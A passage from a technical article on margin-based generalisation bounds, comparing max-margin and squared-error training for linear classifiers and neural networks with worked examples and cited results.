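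Because γ can be chosen freely, the smallest margin need not determine the bound. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and classifier A keeps all of them at least 0.05 from its boundary, though most are only slightly further away. Classifier B has 1% of the examples within 0.2 of its boundary or on the wrong side, and the rest are further out. With c = 1 and without the small confidence terms, the bound is 16.9% for A at γ = 0.05. For B at γ = 0.2 it is 1% + 1.2% + 1.7%, or 3.9%. A few examples near the boundary or on the wrong side add little to the bound if all the others are far away, which supports the soft margin of Cortes and Vapnik over the original rule that no example may fall short of the margin.

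### Why a margin permits rounding

The proof extends the one by Grønlund and colleagues, which turns the infinite set of possible weight vectors into a finite list. One can then bound the chance that each vector on the list has a misleading training error and add up these bounds, as with the 1,000 guessing classifiers in the previous section. But a fine enough list in d dimensions is usually far too long.

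The first step is a random projection, which multiplies each input and each weight vector by a k × d matrix of normally distributed random numbers, reducing each to k numbers. The probability that this changes an input's score by more than ε is about exp(-ε²k), ignoring constants, and doesn't depend on d.

The second step rounds each of the k numbers in the projected weight vector to a nearby value on a grid with spacing about 1/√k. The finite list consists of the vectors this rounding can produce, and its length grows like exp(k), up to a constant in the exponent.

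If the projection and rounding together move a score by less than γ/2, an example with a margin above γ still has a margin above γ/2, and a misclassified example stays below γ/2. The proof can therefore compare training examples and new examples at the threshold γ/2, using only classifiers on the list. When every training example has a margin above γ, the list adds about k/n to the bound, because the logarithm of its length is proportional to k. The few scores that move by γ/2 or more add about exp(-γ²k).

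A larger k makes the rounding more reliable but the list longer. The two errors balance when k is about ln(γ²n)/γ², which makes k/n about ln(γ²n)/(γ²n), the form of the term in the theorem. For γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, k is about 460, ignoring constants, whether there are 4,096 original features or a billion.

Grønlund and colleagues counted every example that rounding moved across the threshold in the wrong direction as a loss. Larsen and Schalburg observed that rounding has nearly the same effect on training examples and new ones, so most of the loss cancels. The random projection has the same distribution in every direction, so the chance that an example crosses the threshold depends only on its original margin. This let them bound the remaining loss with Rademacher complexity. Their approach allows a smaller k when some examples fall short of the margin, and replaces the ln n multiplying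 E_γ in the 2020 bound with ln(e/E_γ).

### What the bounds give for a hundred labels

The table shows the bounds for a margin of 0.1 when the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and every training example meets the margin.

| Bound on true risk | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, R²/(γ²n), average for max-margin training | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Rademacher, 2R/(γ√n), without the confidence term | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
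| Larsen and Schalburg, ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n), before the constant c | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| Hanneke and Kontorovich, 95% confidence, max-margin only | 667 | 67 | 6.7 |

With 100 labels none of the bounds is below 1, so none rules out a classifier that is wrong on every new example. No valid bound for 100 labels and a margin of 0.1 can be below 50%, as an example shows. Suppose inputs come from a huge set of mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and coin flips decide whether each label is +1 or −1. Multiplying each of 100 training inputs by its label, adding the results and dividing by 10 gives a weight vector of length 1 that classifies every training example correctly with a margin of exactly 0.1. But no classifier can beat chance on new examples.

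With n examples, the same construction gives a margin of 1/√n for any labels, so the 2025 theorem starts at that value. A margin is evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds the margin achievable with random labels.

The leading term of the 2025 theorem depends on n and γ only through γ²n, so doubling the margin has the same effect on it as quadrupling the number of labels. With 100 labels, the term is 0.60 at a margin of 0.2, 0.36 at 0.3 and 0.17 at 0.5. Reducing it to 0.10 takes about 49/γ² labels, which is 4,900 at a margin of 0.1 and about 200 at a margin of 0.5. A margin of 0.5 is half the largest possible value, since a boundary through the centre is at most 1 from any point in the ball. These error terms and label counts leave out the constant c, and both are larger if c is above 1.

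The last row of the table is the newest result. The lower limit from 2020 shows that some classifier with the given margin does badly, but that classifier needn't be the one with the largest margin. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020), an earlier paper by Hanneke and Kontorovich, used this distinction to prove a bound without the logarithm for support vector machines.

Their 2026 paper proves a bound of the same form without relying on the earlier paper's claim about support vectors, and it states the constant. For boundaries through the origin, the true risk is at most 648 · (R²/γ² + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 - δ. The proof extends the leave-one-out argument to groups of examples, showing that few groups are entirely misclassified by a classifier trained on the remaining examples. The dependence on n is the best possible, but at a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence the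 bound stays above 1 until there are about 67,000 examples.

### The guarantee doesn't depend on the training method

The 2025 theorem applies to every linear classifier, regardless of how it was trained. If a squared-error classifier and a max-margin classifier both keep every training example at least 0.2 from the boundary, the theorem gives them the same guarantee.

Max-margin training makes the smallest margin as large as possible, so no other classifier has a smaller bound when γ has to be the smallest margin. Squared-error training does not guarantee this. Even a classifier that fits all its training data may have an arbitrarily small margin, as *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) notes, and the available guarantee then depends on the number of dimensions. But when γ can be chosen freely, the max-margin classifier may not have the smallest bound,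 as with A and B above.

The leave-one-out limit of R²/(γ²n) also holds for the perceptron, which starts with all weights at zero, goes through the examples repeatedly, and adds y·x to the weight vector whenever it gets an example wrong. Novikoff's theorem shows that it stops after at most R²/γ² corrections, where γ is the largest margin that any boundary through the origin achieves. Leaving out an example that never triggered a correction doesn't change the run, so the final classifier still gets that example right. The perceptron therefore makes at most R²/γ² leave-one-out errors, even though it may stop at a boundary that almost touches a training example. The limit requires a wide-margin boundary to exist, but training doesn't have to find it.

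Raginsky and Recht give a similar bound for minimum-norm interpolation, which fits every label exactly with the shortest possible weight vector. If a weight vector of length B gives every input in the population its exact label, +1 or -1, then the expected squared error on new examples is at most R²B²/n for some training set size up to n. The corresponding bound on the error rate of max-margin training is also R²B²/n, but there B is the length of a vector that gives every input a score margin of at least 1. An exact fit always meets this looser requirement, so the shortest vector for max-margin training is never longer and its bound is never worse. The advantage is limited because a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller error. Comparing the actual errors requires assumptions about the data distribution.

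Max-margin and squared-error training also face the same worst-case limit. Grønlund and colleagues proved that for every learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which some classifier has a margin of γ on the whole training set, but with probability at least 1/100 the algorithm's own classifier has a true risk of at least a constant times R²/(γ²n). The existence of a large-margin classifier therefore can't guarantee either method a better rate.

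Leave-one-out testing even reverses the ranking of the two methods on the four points from the first section. Max-margin training classifies all four correctly when it trains on them but makes two leave-one-out errors, one of them a tie. Squared-error training misclassifies the positive example at 1 whether or not that example is in the training set, and makes no other leave-one-out error.

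## How is each objective trained in a neural network?

The bounds in the previous section treat the features as fixed. When the whole network is trained, the loss also shapes the features. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss to find its slope with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. These slopes make up the gradient. Training moves each weight a small step against its slope, and the learning rate scales the step.

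If the last layer computes a score f = w·h + b from the features h, the gradient for w is the slope of the loss with respect to f, multiplied by h. The gradient for h is the same slope multiplied by w, and the earlier layers are trained using only this gradient. Changing the loss therefore changes only how the slope is calculated, which is one number for each score of each example.

### A max-margin last layer

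Some early systems trained a network with an ordinary loss, froze it, and then fitted a support vector machine to its features. Tang (2013), in *Deep Learning using Linear Support Vector Machines*, points out that the lower layers then never adapt to the margin objective. Tang trained all the layers together by minimising

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 - y·f(x))²

where the sum runs over the training examples. Dividing by Cn gives the averaged form from the first section, with λ = 1/(Cn). For one example, the gradient with respect to the features is

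- hinge loss: -C·y·w if y·f(x) < 1, otherwise zero
- squared hinge loss: -2C·y·w·(1 - y·f(x)) if y·f(x) < 1, otherwise zero

Suppose w = (1, -2), b = 0 and C = 1, and a positive example has features (0.5, 0.5). Its score is -0.5, which falls short of the margin by 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the hinge gradient would move the features to (0.6, 0.3), where the score is 0. The squared hinge gradient is three times as large and would move them to (0.8, -0.1), where the score is 1. The features are outputs of earlier layers, so backpropagation adjusts the weights of those layers in the direction that would bring the features closer to these values.

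Tang used the squared hinge loss, which did slightly better than the hinge loss most of the time. It is also smooth at a score margin of 1, where the hinge loss has a kink. Geoffrey Hinton had already described the same objective in 1989, three years before the max-margin algorithm of Boser and colleagues.

The hinge and squared hinge losses also combine examples differently. If every example in a batch falls short of the margin, the hinge update depends only on the average gradient of the scores in each class. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* proves this for the ranking problem and shows that the squared hinge loss adds a correction that depends on which examples fall furthest short.

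### Margin losses for many classes

The simplest extension to K classes is one-against-the-rest, which Tang used. Each class has its own score and its own two-class problem, in which its examples have the label +1 and all others have -1. The loss is the sum of the K hinge losses.

Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, defined a margin for all the classes at once. This gives the multiclass hinge loss from the first section, max(0, 1 + largest rival score - correct score). Weston and Watkins's related loss sums max(0, 1 + rival score - correct score) over all rivals.

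Suppose that the correct class A has a score of 1.2, and its rivals B and C have scores of 0.5 and 0.4. The losses and their slopes are then:

| Loss | Value | Slope for A | Slope for B | Slope for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-against-the-rest | 2.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Crammer-Singer | 0.3 | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weston-Watkins | 0.5 | -2 | 1 | 1 |

Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. The one-against-the-rest loss does not change A, because its score is already above 1, and lowers both rivals towards -1. The Crammer-Singer loss raises A and lowers only B, the closest rival. Adding 4 to all three scores would not change the prediction or the Crammer-Singer and Weston-Watkins losses, but it would raise the one-against-the-rest loss from 2.9 to 10.9.

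In *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016) compared nine multiclass support vector machines. They recommend the Weston-Watkins form, or one-against-the-rest where training time is the main concern. Their classifiers used fixed features, so the ranking may not carry over to neural networks. They also show that one-against-the-rest shares a weakness of the Crammer-Singer loss. If no class has a probability of at least one half, the ideal one-against-the-rest score is -1 for every class, so the scores don't favour any class.

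The same name can refer to different formulas. *Resource-Efficient Gesture Recognition through Convexified Attention* (2026) associates the name Crammer-Singer with the largest-rival form, as above, but *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) gives that name to the sum over all rivals.

### What happens beyond the margin

Under either hinge loss, an example beyond the margin contributes no gradient to any layer. Collobert and Bengio (2004), in *Links between Perceptrons, MLPs and SVMs*, argue that this helps limit the classifier's capacity, even without a weight penalty.

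They study a linear classifier that starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time. If an example has a score margin of 1 or less, the algorithm adds η·y·x to w, where η is the learning rate. Otherwise it does nothing. With b = 0, each update changes ‖w‖² by 2η·y(w·x) + η²‖x‖². Since updates happen only when y(w·x) ≤ 1, the increase is at most 2η + η²R² for inputs in a ball of radius R. After t updates,

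‖w‖² ≤ t(2η + η²R²)

R²‖w‖² limits the capacity, by the argument in the second section. With R = 1 and η = 0.01, ‖w‖² is at most 2.01 after 100 updates, so the capacity is at most about 3. After 10,000 updates, the limits are 201 and about 202. A small learning rate or early stopping (ending training before the loss reaches its minimum) can therefore partly replace a weight penalty.

If some boundary through the origin separates the examples with margin γ, training makes at most (2/η + R²)/γ² updates before stopping on its own. For γ = 0.1 and the same R and η, the limit is 20,100 updates. The final margin is at least 0.0498, about half the largest possible.

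Collobert and Bengio left out the penalty because, as they show, reaching the exact max-margin solution with one-example-at-a-time updates takes at least 1/(nηλ) passes through the data. With 10,000 examples and ηλ = 10⁻⁷, their best setting, that is 1,000 passes.

Under squared error, weight growth has a similar limit. Each update adds 2η(1 - m)·y·x, where m is the score margin, and the same calculation shows that ‖w‖² grows by at most η/(1 - ηR²) per update, provided ηR² is below 1. With η = 0.01 and R = 1, this is 0.0101, about half the hinge loss figure. But squared error updates the weights on nearly every example in every pass, so the limit on ‖w‖² keeps rising with training time, whereas hinge updates become rarer as more examples reach the margin. Early stopping can therefore control capacity under both objectives.

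Collobert and Bengio extend the hinge result to networks with one hidden layer, where it limits the length of the output weights as long as the features stay inside a ball of fixed radius. Their hidden units have outputs between -1 and 1, so with N units the radius is at most √N.

### Squared error on raw scores

When squared error is applied directly to the score, its gradient with respect to the features is -2(1 - m)·y·w. This equals the squared hinge gradient (with C = 1) up to a score margin of 1. Beyond that margin, squared error pulls over-confident scores down, which also pushes the features back towards the boundary.

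In *Maximizing the Margin with Feed-forward Neural Networks* (2002), Romero and Alquézar proposed reducing the influence of points beyond the margin, which they called "superclassified". They multiplied the error of each correctly classified example by exp(-m^α), where m is the example's score margin and α is a chosen exponent. With α = 9, the weight is 0.998 at m = 0.5 but about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ at m = 1.5. As α grows, the weight tends to 1 for points inside the margin and 0 for points beyond it, which turns squared error into the squared hinge loss. They proved that, for separable data, the max-margin boundary minimises the weighted error in this limit. On two small two-dimensional datasets, training that started from the least-squares boundary reached the max-margin boundary when α was large enough.

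### Squared error after a sigmoid or softmax

Another remedy is to squash the score before comparing it with the target. With two classes, the usual function is the sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(-f)), which maps any score f to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as the probability of the positive class. The target is 1 or 0, and the loss is the squared difference between p and the target. A very high score for a positive example now gives p close to 1, so confident correct answers add almost no loss.

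Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 - p), where p is the sigmoid's output. For a positive example, the slope of the squared error with respect to the score is therefore -2(1 - p) · p(1 - p). If the network is confidently wrong, p is close to 0 and so is this slope. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the logarithm cancels the factor of p, which leaves a slope of -(1 - p), close to -1 for the same example.

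The table shows the push on a positive example's score, which is the slope with its sign reversed. A positive push raises the score.

| Loss | Confidently wrong, f = -5 | Undecided, f = 0 | Very confidently right, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on raw score | 12 | 2 | -8 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Squared error after sigmoid | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.00009 |

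Raw squared error has a gradient with respect to the score about 900 times as large as that of squared error after a sigmoid on the confidently wrong example. It is also the only loss that lowers the score on the very confidently right example, where its gradient is two-thirds as large as on the wrong one.

If training acted on this one score alone, in small steps, the logistic loss would raise it from -5 to 0 in about 6 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate), while squared error after a sigmoid would take 83. Starting from -10, the logistic loss would take about 11 units and squared error about 11,000.

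The small gradient is an advantage if the label is wrong. A mislabelled example that the network confidently contradicts produces almost no gradient under squared error after a sigmoid, but a gradient of magnitude 12 under raw squared error or the squared hinge loss. This could matter when there are few labels, because each one carries more weight. But early in training, a network is often confidently wrong about correct labels too, and the loss is the same in both cases.

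Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013), in *Cross-Entropy vs. Squared Error Training*, saw this problem in practice. They used the softmax function, the counterpart of the sigmoid for many classes, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the outputs add up to 1. Their speech recogniser had 4,500 output classes and trained on 50 hours of English. From random starting weights, the network got 30.9% of the test words wrong when trained with cross-entropy and 47.4% wrong with squared error, even though they had searched separately for good squared-error settings. On handwriting, the error rates were 22.7% with cross-entropy and 24.4% with squared error. Their plots showed that many misclassified examples had almost no gradient.

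Squared error did help as a finishing step. After checking that more cross-entropy training brought no further gain, Golik and colleagues continued training their networks with squared error, which lowered the word error to 30.5% for speech and 21.9% for handwriting. After cross-entropy training, few examples were confidently wrong, so the vanishing gradient mattered less.

### How the delay grows with the number of classes

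With K classes and all scores starting at zero, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 1/K, so the extra factor is small from the beginning. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, calculate the resulting delay for a linear classifier. In their simplest model, every class has a single input vector, these vectors are perpendicular to each other, and there is no noise. If a class makes up a share π of the data, the probability p that the classifier gives to its correct label grows at the rate

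- cross-entropy: (K/(K-1)) · π · p(1 - p)²
- squared error after softmax: (K/(K-1))² · π · p²(1 - p)³

The second rate contains an extra factor of (K/(K-1)) · p(1 - p). The time to learn a class is therefore proportional to K/π, compared with (log K)/π for cross-entropy. For squared error on raw scores it is proportional to 1/π, regardless of K. Solving their equations for the time until p reaches one half, or until the raw score reaches half its target, gives:

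| Loss | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on raw scores | 0.35/π | 0.35/π |
| Cross-entropy | 2.8/π | 7.9/π |
| Squared error after softmax | 14/π | 1,020/π |

A higher learning rate would not remove the delay. With 1,000 classes, the extra factor is about 0.001 at the start but about 0.25 when p is one half, so a rate high enough to offset the slow start would later be about 250 times too high. Squared error after softmax is also slower once the classifier has learned every class, because its cross-entropy then falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the training time, compared with 1/t under cross-entropy training.

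The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it describes how fast training goes, not the test error after training on a few labels. Tsiolis and colleagues also caution that the comparison with raw scores is not quite fair, because a classifier trained on raw scores doesn't produce probabilities.

### The rescaled squared loss

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, removed the softmax layer when they trained with squared error, because it seemed to impede training. Using raw scores is also a problem when there are many classes, because their loss averages the squared errors over the classes. The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so with 1,000 classes, a network that outputs zero for everything has a loss of only 0.001. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is then -0.002.

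For such tasks they used a rescaled version,

(1/K) · (k·(f_correct - M)² + sum of the squared scores of the other classes)

where k gives the correct class more weight and M replaces 1 as its target. With 1,000 classes they set k = 15 and M = 30. The all-zero network then has a loss of 13.5 and a slope of -0.9 for the correct class, 450 times as steep as before. For two speech datasets with 42 and 52 classes they set k = 1 and M = 15. Most of their tasks had fewer classes and needed no rescaling, and neither did a text dataset with 204.

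For a linear layer on fixed features, M does not affect the final predictions. The least-squares solution is proportional to the targets, with or without a weight penalty, so M multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. In a full network M can still matter, because it changes how far the scores must move from their initial values. Changing k alters even the linear solution, because it gives errors on the correct class more weight.

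### Why comparisons of the two objectives are hard to read

Hui and Belkin call their loss the Brier score, but Glenn Brier proposed that score in 1950 for probability forecasts, and their loss acts on raw scores. They also cite an earlier comparison of squared error and cross-entropy by Golik and colleagues, who kept the softmax. From random starting weights, Golik and colleagues found squared error clearly worse than cross-entropy, whereas Hui and Belkin found it as good or better on 22 of 28 tasks. These results need not contradict each other, because one paper applied squared error to softmax probabilities and the other to raw scores.

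Each loss needs its own settings, even with the same formula. Ignoring the constant b, a step on one example with learning rate η changes its score by η·‖h‖² times the push in the table above. For raw squared error, this multiplies the gap between the score and its target by 1 - 2η‖h‖². If η‖h‖² is above 1, the gap grows with every step and training diverges. With 3,072 features of size about 1 (the width of the last hidden layer in two of Tang's networks), η must stay below about 0.0003. The push of the hinge loss never exceeds 1, so too high a rate makes the score overshoot the margin, but the error does not keep growing with every step. Averaging over classes, as Hui and Belkin do, divides the step by K, so a learning rate that suits one version of squared error can be far too small for another.

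The weight penalty also depends on the scale of the features. If the features become ten times as large, a weight vector one-tenth as long gives the same scores, and the penalty λ‖w‖² falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Networks trained with different losses may have features of different sizes, so the same λ can be a strong penalty in one network and a negligible one in another.

Researchers have tuned the settings for each loss in different ways. For one image dataset, Tang used validation data to choose C, the weight penalty and the learning rate separately for the margin loss and for cross-entropy, but on handwritten digits changed only the last layer. The margin loss had the lower test error on both. Hui and Belkin kept settings that others had tuned for cross-entropy and adjusted only the learning rate and, for many classes, k and M. This probably favours cross-entropy, which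 makes their results for squared error more convincing. Golik and colleagues searched over several settings for squared error, and on handwriting their best learning rate for it was ten times the one for cross-entropy.

A failure is harder to interpret when the settings were carried over from another kind of network. *MCEL* (2026) took a modified hinge loss that had worked well in networks with one-bit weights and applied it to quantised networks, which store their weights with a few bits each. Accuracy was much lower than with cross-entropy, and in many cases training did not converge. The hinge loss may work poorly in such networks, or it may have needed a different margin, learning rate or scale.

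Tuning each loss separately requires holding some labelled examples out of training. With 100 validation examples and a true error rate of 10%, the measured error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so a search over many settings will often pick one that scored well by chance. When labels are few, the choice of settings can affect the result as much as the choice between max-margin and squared-error training.

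## Does the margin argument carry over to networks that learn their own features?

Large-margin guarantees assume a linear classifier on features that don't depend on the labels. A network learns its features from the labelled examples, so it can reach a large margin in two ways that don't improve its predictions on new examples.

The first is scaling. *Effects of the optimisation of the margin distribution on generalisation* (Szymanski, Gao and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the final weight vector has length 1, multiplying the features and the constant b by some number multiplies every geometric margin by the same number. Doubling both therefore doubles the margin without changing any prediction, and the layer below can double the features by doubling its own weights.

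The second is to learn features that separate whatever labels the training set has. A flexible enough network could map every positive training example to the feature value +1 and every negative one to -1. The final layer's margin would then equal the radius R of the features. With 1,000 examples, the leave-one-out limit R²/(γ²n) would be 0.1%, even if the labels were random and the true risk was 50%. The limit doesn't apply because the features depend on the labels.

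Networks can fit arbitrary labels in practice. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across an image) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached zero training error whether the labels were true or random. With more than two classes, the score margin is the correct class's score minus the largest rival score. Its distribution over the training set looked similar for the true and random labels.

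Szymanski and colleagues gave a support vector machine one feature per training example, e^(-δ·distance), where δ is adjustable and distance is measured from the input to that example. As δ grew, the geometric margin rose steadily, but the test error fell to a minimum and then rose again. Dividing the margin by the radius of the features wouldn't make it track test error, because a larger δ makes every feature smaller and so raises the ratio even faster.

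### Dividing by how far the network stretches its input

Dividing a linear classifier's score margin by ‖w‖ gives a distance, because ‖w‖ is the most the score can change when the input moves by one unit. The corresponding quantity for a network is its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in the input. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. ReLU, the usual non-linear function, replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the distance between two vectors. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant.

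Suppose a two-layer network with one score has spectral norms of 2 and 3, and a training example has a score margin of 12. The input must move by at least 12/(2 × 3) = 2 before the prediction changes. Doubling both weight matrices raises the score margin to 48 and the product of the norms to 24, so the ratio is still 2. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) argues that a generalization bound that uses the margin without normalising it is invalid, because scaling up the weights would shrink the bound.

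*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a local version of this ratio, dividing an example's score margin by the rate at which the scores change in a chosen direction. It proves that, when a linear approximation holds, this ratio is roughly a lower limit on how far the input can move in that direction before the prediction changes. In a small test by Bartlett and colleagues, random noise changed 5.86% of predictions on the 100 images with the lowest margins and 0.04% on images with high margins.

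### The 2017 bound for deep networks

A large distance to the boundary doesn't yet limit the test error, because there may be very many networks with such distances. Bartlett and colleagues bound their number as well. Up to constants and some logarithms, their theorem is that, with probability at least 1 - δ,

true risk ≤ E_γ + (‖X‖/n) · S · ln(W)/γ + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

where S = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2)

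The symbols are:

- E_γ is the share of training examples with a score margin of γ or less. As in the linear theorem of 2025, one can choose γ after training.
- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the n training inputs. If they lie in a ball of radius R, ‖X‖/n is at most R/√n.
- s_i is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, for each of the L layers. The formula assumes that the non-linear functions, like ReLU, don't increase distances. Otherwise each adds its own factor.
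- b_i measures how far layer i is from a reference matrix chosen before training. It is the sum of the lengths of the rows of the difference. The reference can be zero, or the identity matrix for networks whose layers pass their input along and add a correction.
- W is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the inputs.

For one layer with a single score and a zero reference, S is ‖w‖, and the middle term has the same form as the linear bound, R‖w‖/(γ√n), apart from the logarithm.

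The proof extends the rounding argument for linear classifiers. It rounds the weights of each layer in turn, and an error made in one layer grows by at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms, which is why S contains a product. The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error among the layers to minimize the number of rounded networks.

The second factor of S can be very large. If a network has five layers of 1,000 units and each weight matrix is a rotation, every spectral norm is 1 and every b_i is 1,000, so the second factor is (5 × 100)^(3/2), or about 11,180. Such a network can't lengthen its input, so no score margin can exceed about 1.4R. With 50,000 training examples, the middle term is therefore at least 35 before constants and logarithms. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 60 million examples.

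Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, describe almost all existing generalisation bounds as vacuous on current deep learning tasks, meaning that the bounds guarantee nothing better than guessing. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017, but for networks with randomised weights and by optimising the bound itself.

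Later theorems mostly keep the same ratio of complexity to margin. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard spread, can shrink these bounds by a factor that may be exponential in the number of such layers. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) treats training as a trade-off between complexity and margin, and presents max-margin training and label smoothing (training towards softened targets) as ways to keep the margin large.

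A bound can be far above 1 and still rank tasks correctly. After normalisation, the margins of Bartlett and colleagues' network were clearly larger with the true CIFAR-10 labels than with random ones. They were larger still on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many methods classify with about 1% error. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, the margins were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the test error was high. Weight decay had no visible effect on the margins, which is awkward for the theory because structural risk minimisation recommends a weight penalty to enlarge them.

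### The argument that such bounds can't explain generalisation

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found that leading generalization bounds could grow with the size of the training set while the test error shrank. They also argued that tightening the bounds may not be enough, because uniform convergence itself can fail to explain generalization.

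In a simple linear example, each input is the sum of a weak signal and a noise vector. The signal is +s or -s depending on the label, with ‖s‖² = 0.005, and the noise has length 1 and points in a random direction in a million-dimensional space. A simple training method sets the weight vector to the sum of y·x over 100 examples. The first gradient step from zero has the same direction under any of the four losses in the first section.

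On a new example, the score margin is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, give or take about 0.01, so the classifier is almost never wrong. On a training example it is about 1.5, because the example's own noise is part of the weight vector and adds 1. If we reverse the noise in all 100 training inputs but keep the signal and the labels, the score margins fall to 0.5 - 1 = -0.5, and the classifier misclassifies all 100.

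The reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform guarantee has to cover every classifier that training might produce, and for practically every sample, one of those classifiers misclassifies the whole sample but has a true risk near zero. The guaranteed bound on the gap between sample error and true risk therefore can't be much below 1, however carefully one restricts the family of classifiers.

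We also can't tell from the margin how good this classifier is. Divided by the length of the weight vector, the training margins are about 0.12, only slightly more than the 0.1 that a classifier can reach on 100 perpendicular inputs with random labels.

The argument rules out guarantees that bound the gap between true risk and training error in both directions, whereas a user only needs to know that the true risk isn't much higher. It also doesn't rule out other methods of proof. For instance, leaving out one example at a time gives a score margin of about 0.495 on each omitted example, so the leave-one-out error is correctly zero. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in whose predictions on new inputs are nearly the same. Here, the stand-in is the classifier with the noise removed from its weights.

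### Do margins predict test error?

Even if the bounds are too loose to use as guarantees, margins might still indicate which networks will do well. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tested this on 756 networks: 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 deeper residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. They varied settings such as width, weight decay and data augmentation, and tried to predict the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy).

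For each network, they estimated how far every correctly classified training example was from the decision boundary, at the input and at three hidden layers. They divided the distances at each layer by the spread of that layer's outputs, which cancels the effect of scaling. Five summary statistics per layer, such as the median and the quartiles, gave 20 numbers, and a linear formula in the logarithms of those numbers predicted the gap.

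The formula explained 94%, 87% and 97% of the variation in the gap for the three groups, after adjusting for the number of statistics. On networks held out from the fitting, it explained 90%, 81% and 96%. Five statistics of the 2017 spectrally normalised margins explained 73% in the first group. In a smaller study, *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), the area under the curve of sorted normalised margins predicted the relative test performance of 100 convolutional networks that differed in the size of their initial weights.

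These are correlations, and a setting such as depth can change both the margin and the test error without one causing the other. The 2018 networks also differed widely in training error. In their 2019 study, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore trained networks to the same low cross-entropy, using all 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven settings on CIFAR-10. With repeats and a second dataset, the study covered more than 10,000 networks and 40 measures.

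They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure ranks the networks in the same order as the generalisation gap, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and -1 if they are reversed. The last column gives the equivalent share of pairs of networks ranked correctly.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound similar to that of 2017 | -0.537 | 23% |
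| Number of weights | -0.175 | 41% |
| Inverse of the score margin, not normalised | 0.124 | 56% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.484 | 74% |
| The true gap plus a little random noise | 0.714 | 86% |

(The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness is high if small changes to the weights raise the training error.)

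The spectral bound did worse than chance, mainly because it grows with depth, whereas the deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps. The raw margin did only slightly better than chance overall. The correlation was 0.758 when only depth varied, but -0.593 when only dropout (randomly switching off units during training) varied, so in that case networks with larger margins tended to have larger gaps.

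An average can also hide complete failures, as Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They tested 24 measures with 1.6 million comparisons between pairs of networks that differed in one setting, and looked at each measure's worst case. For every measure there was at least one change of setting whose effect it predicted wrongly in every run. Most measures did correctly predict the effect of adding training data. Some norm-based bounds grew with the training set, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found, but mostly in small, shallow networks.

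The measures can also change greatly when training is altered in ways that hardly affect the classifier. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer residual network on FashionMNIST clothing images. With one common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets, while with another, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it to between 100,000 and a million. The test error barely changed, and dividing by the margin didn't remove these large changes in the path norm.

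Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should reflect differences between the classifiers that optimisers reach, but they want it to change only when the predictions or the test error change. On the evidence so far, large normalised margins go with low test error among similar networks trained in similar ways, but comparisons between different kinds of network are unreliable.

### What happens when an experimenter sets the margin

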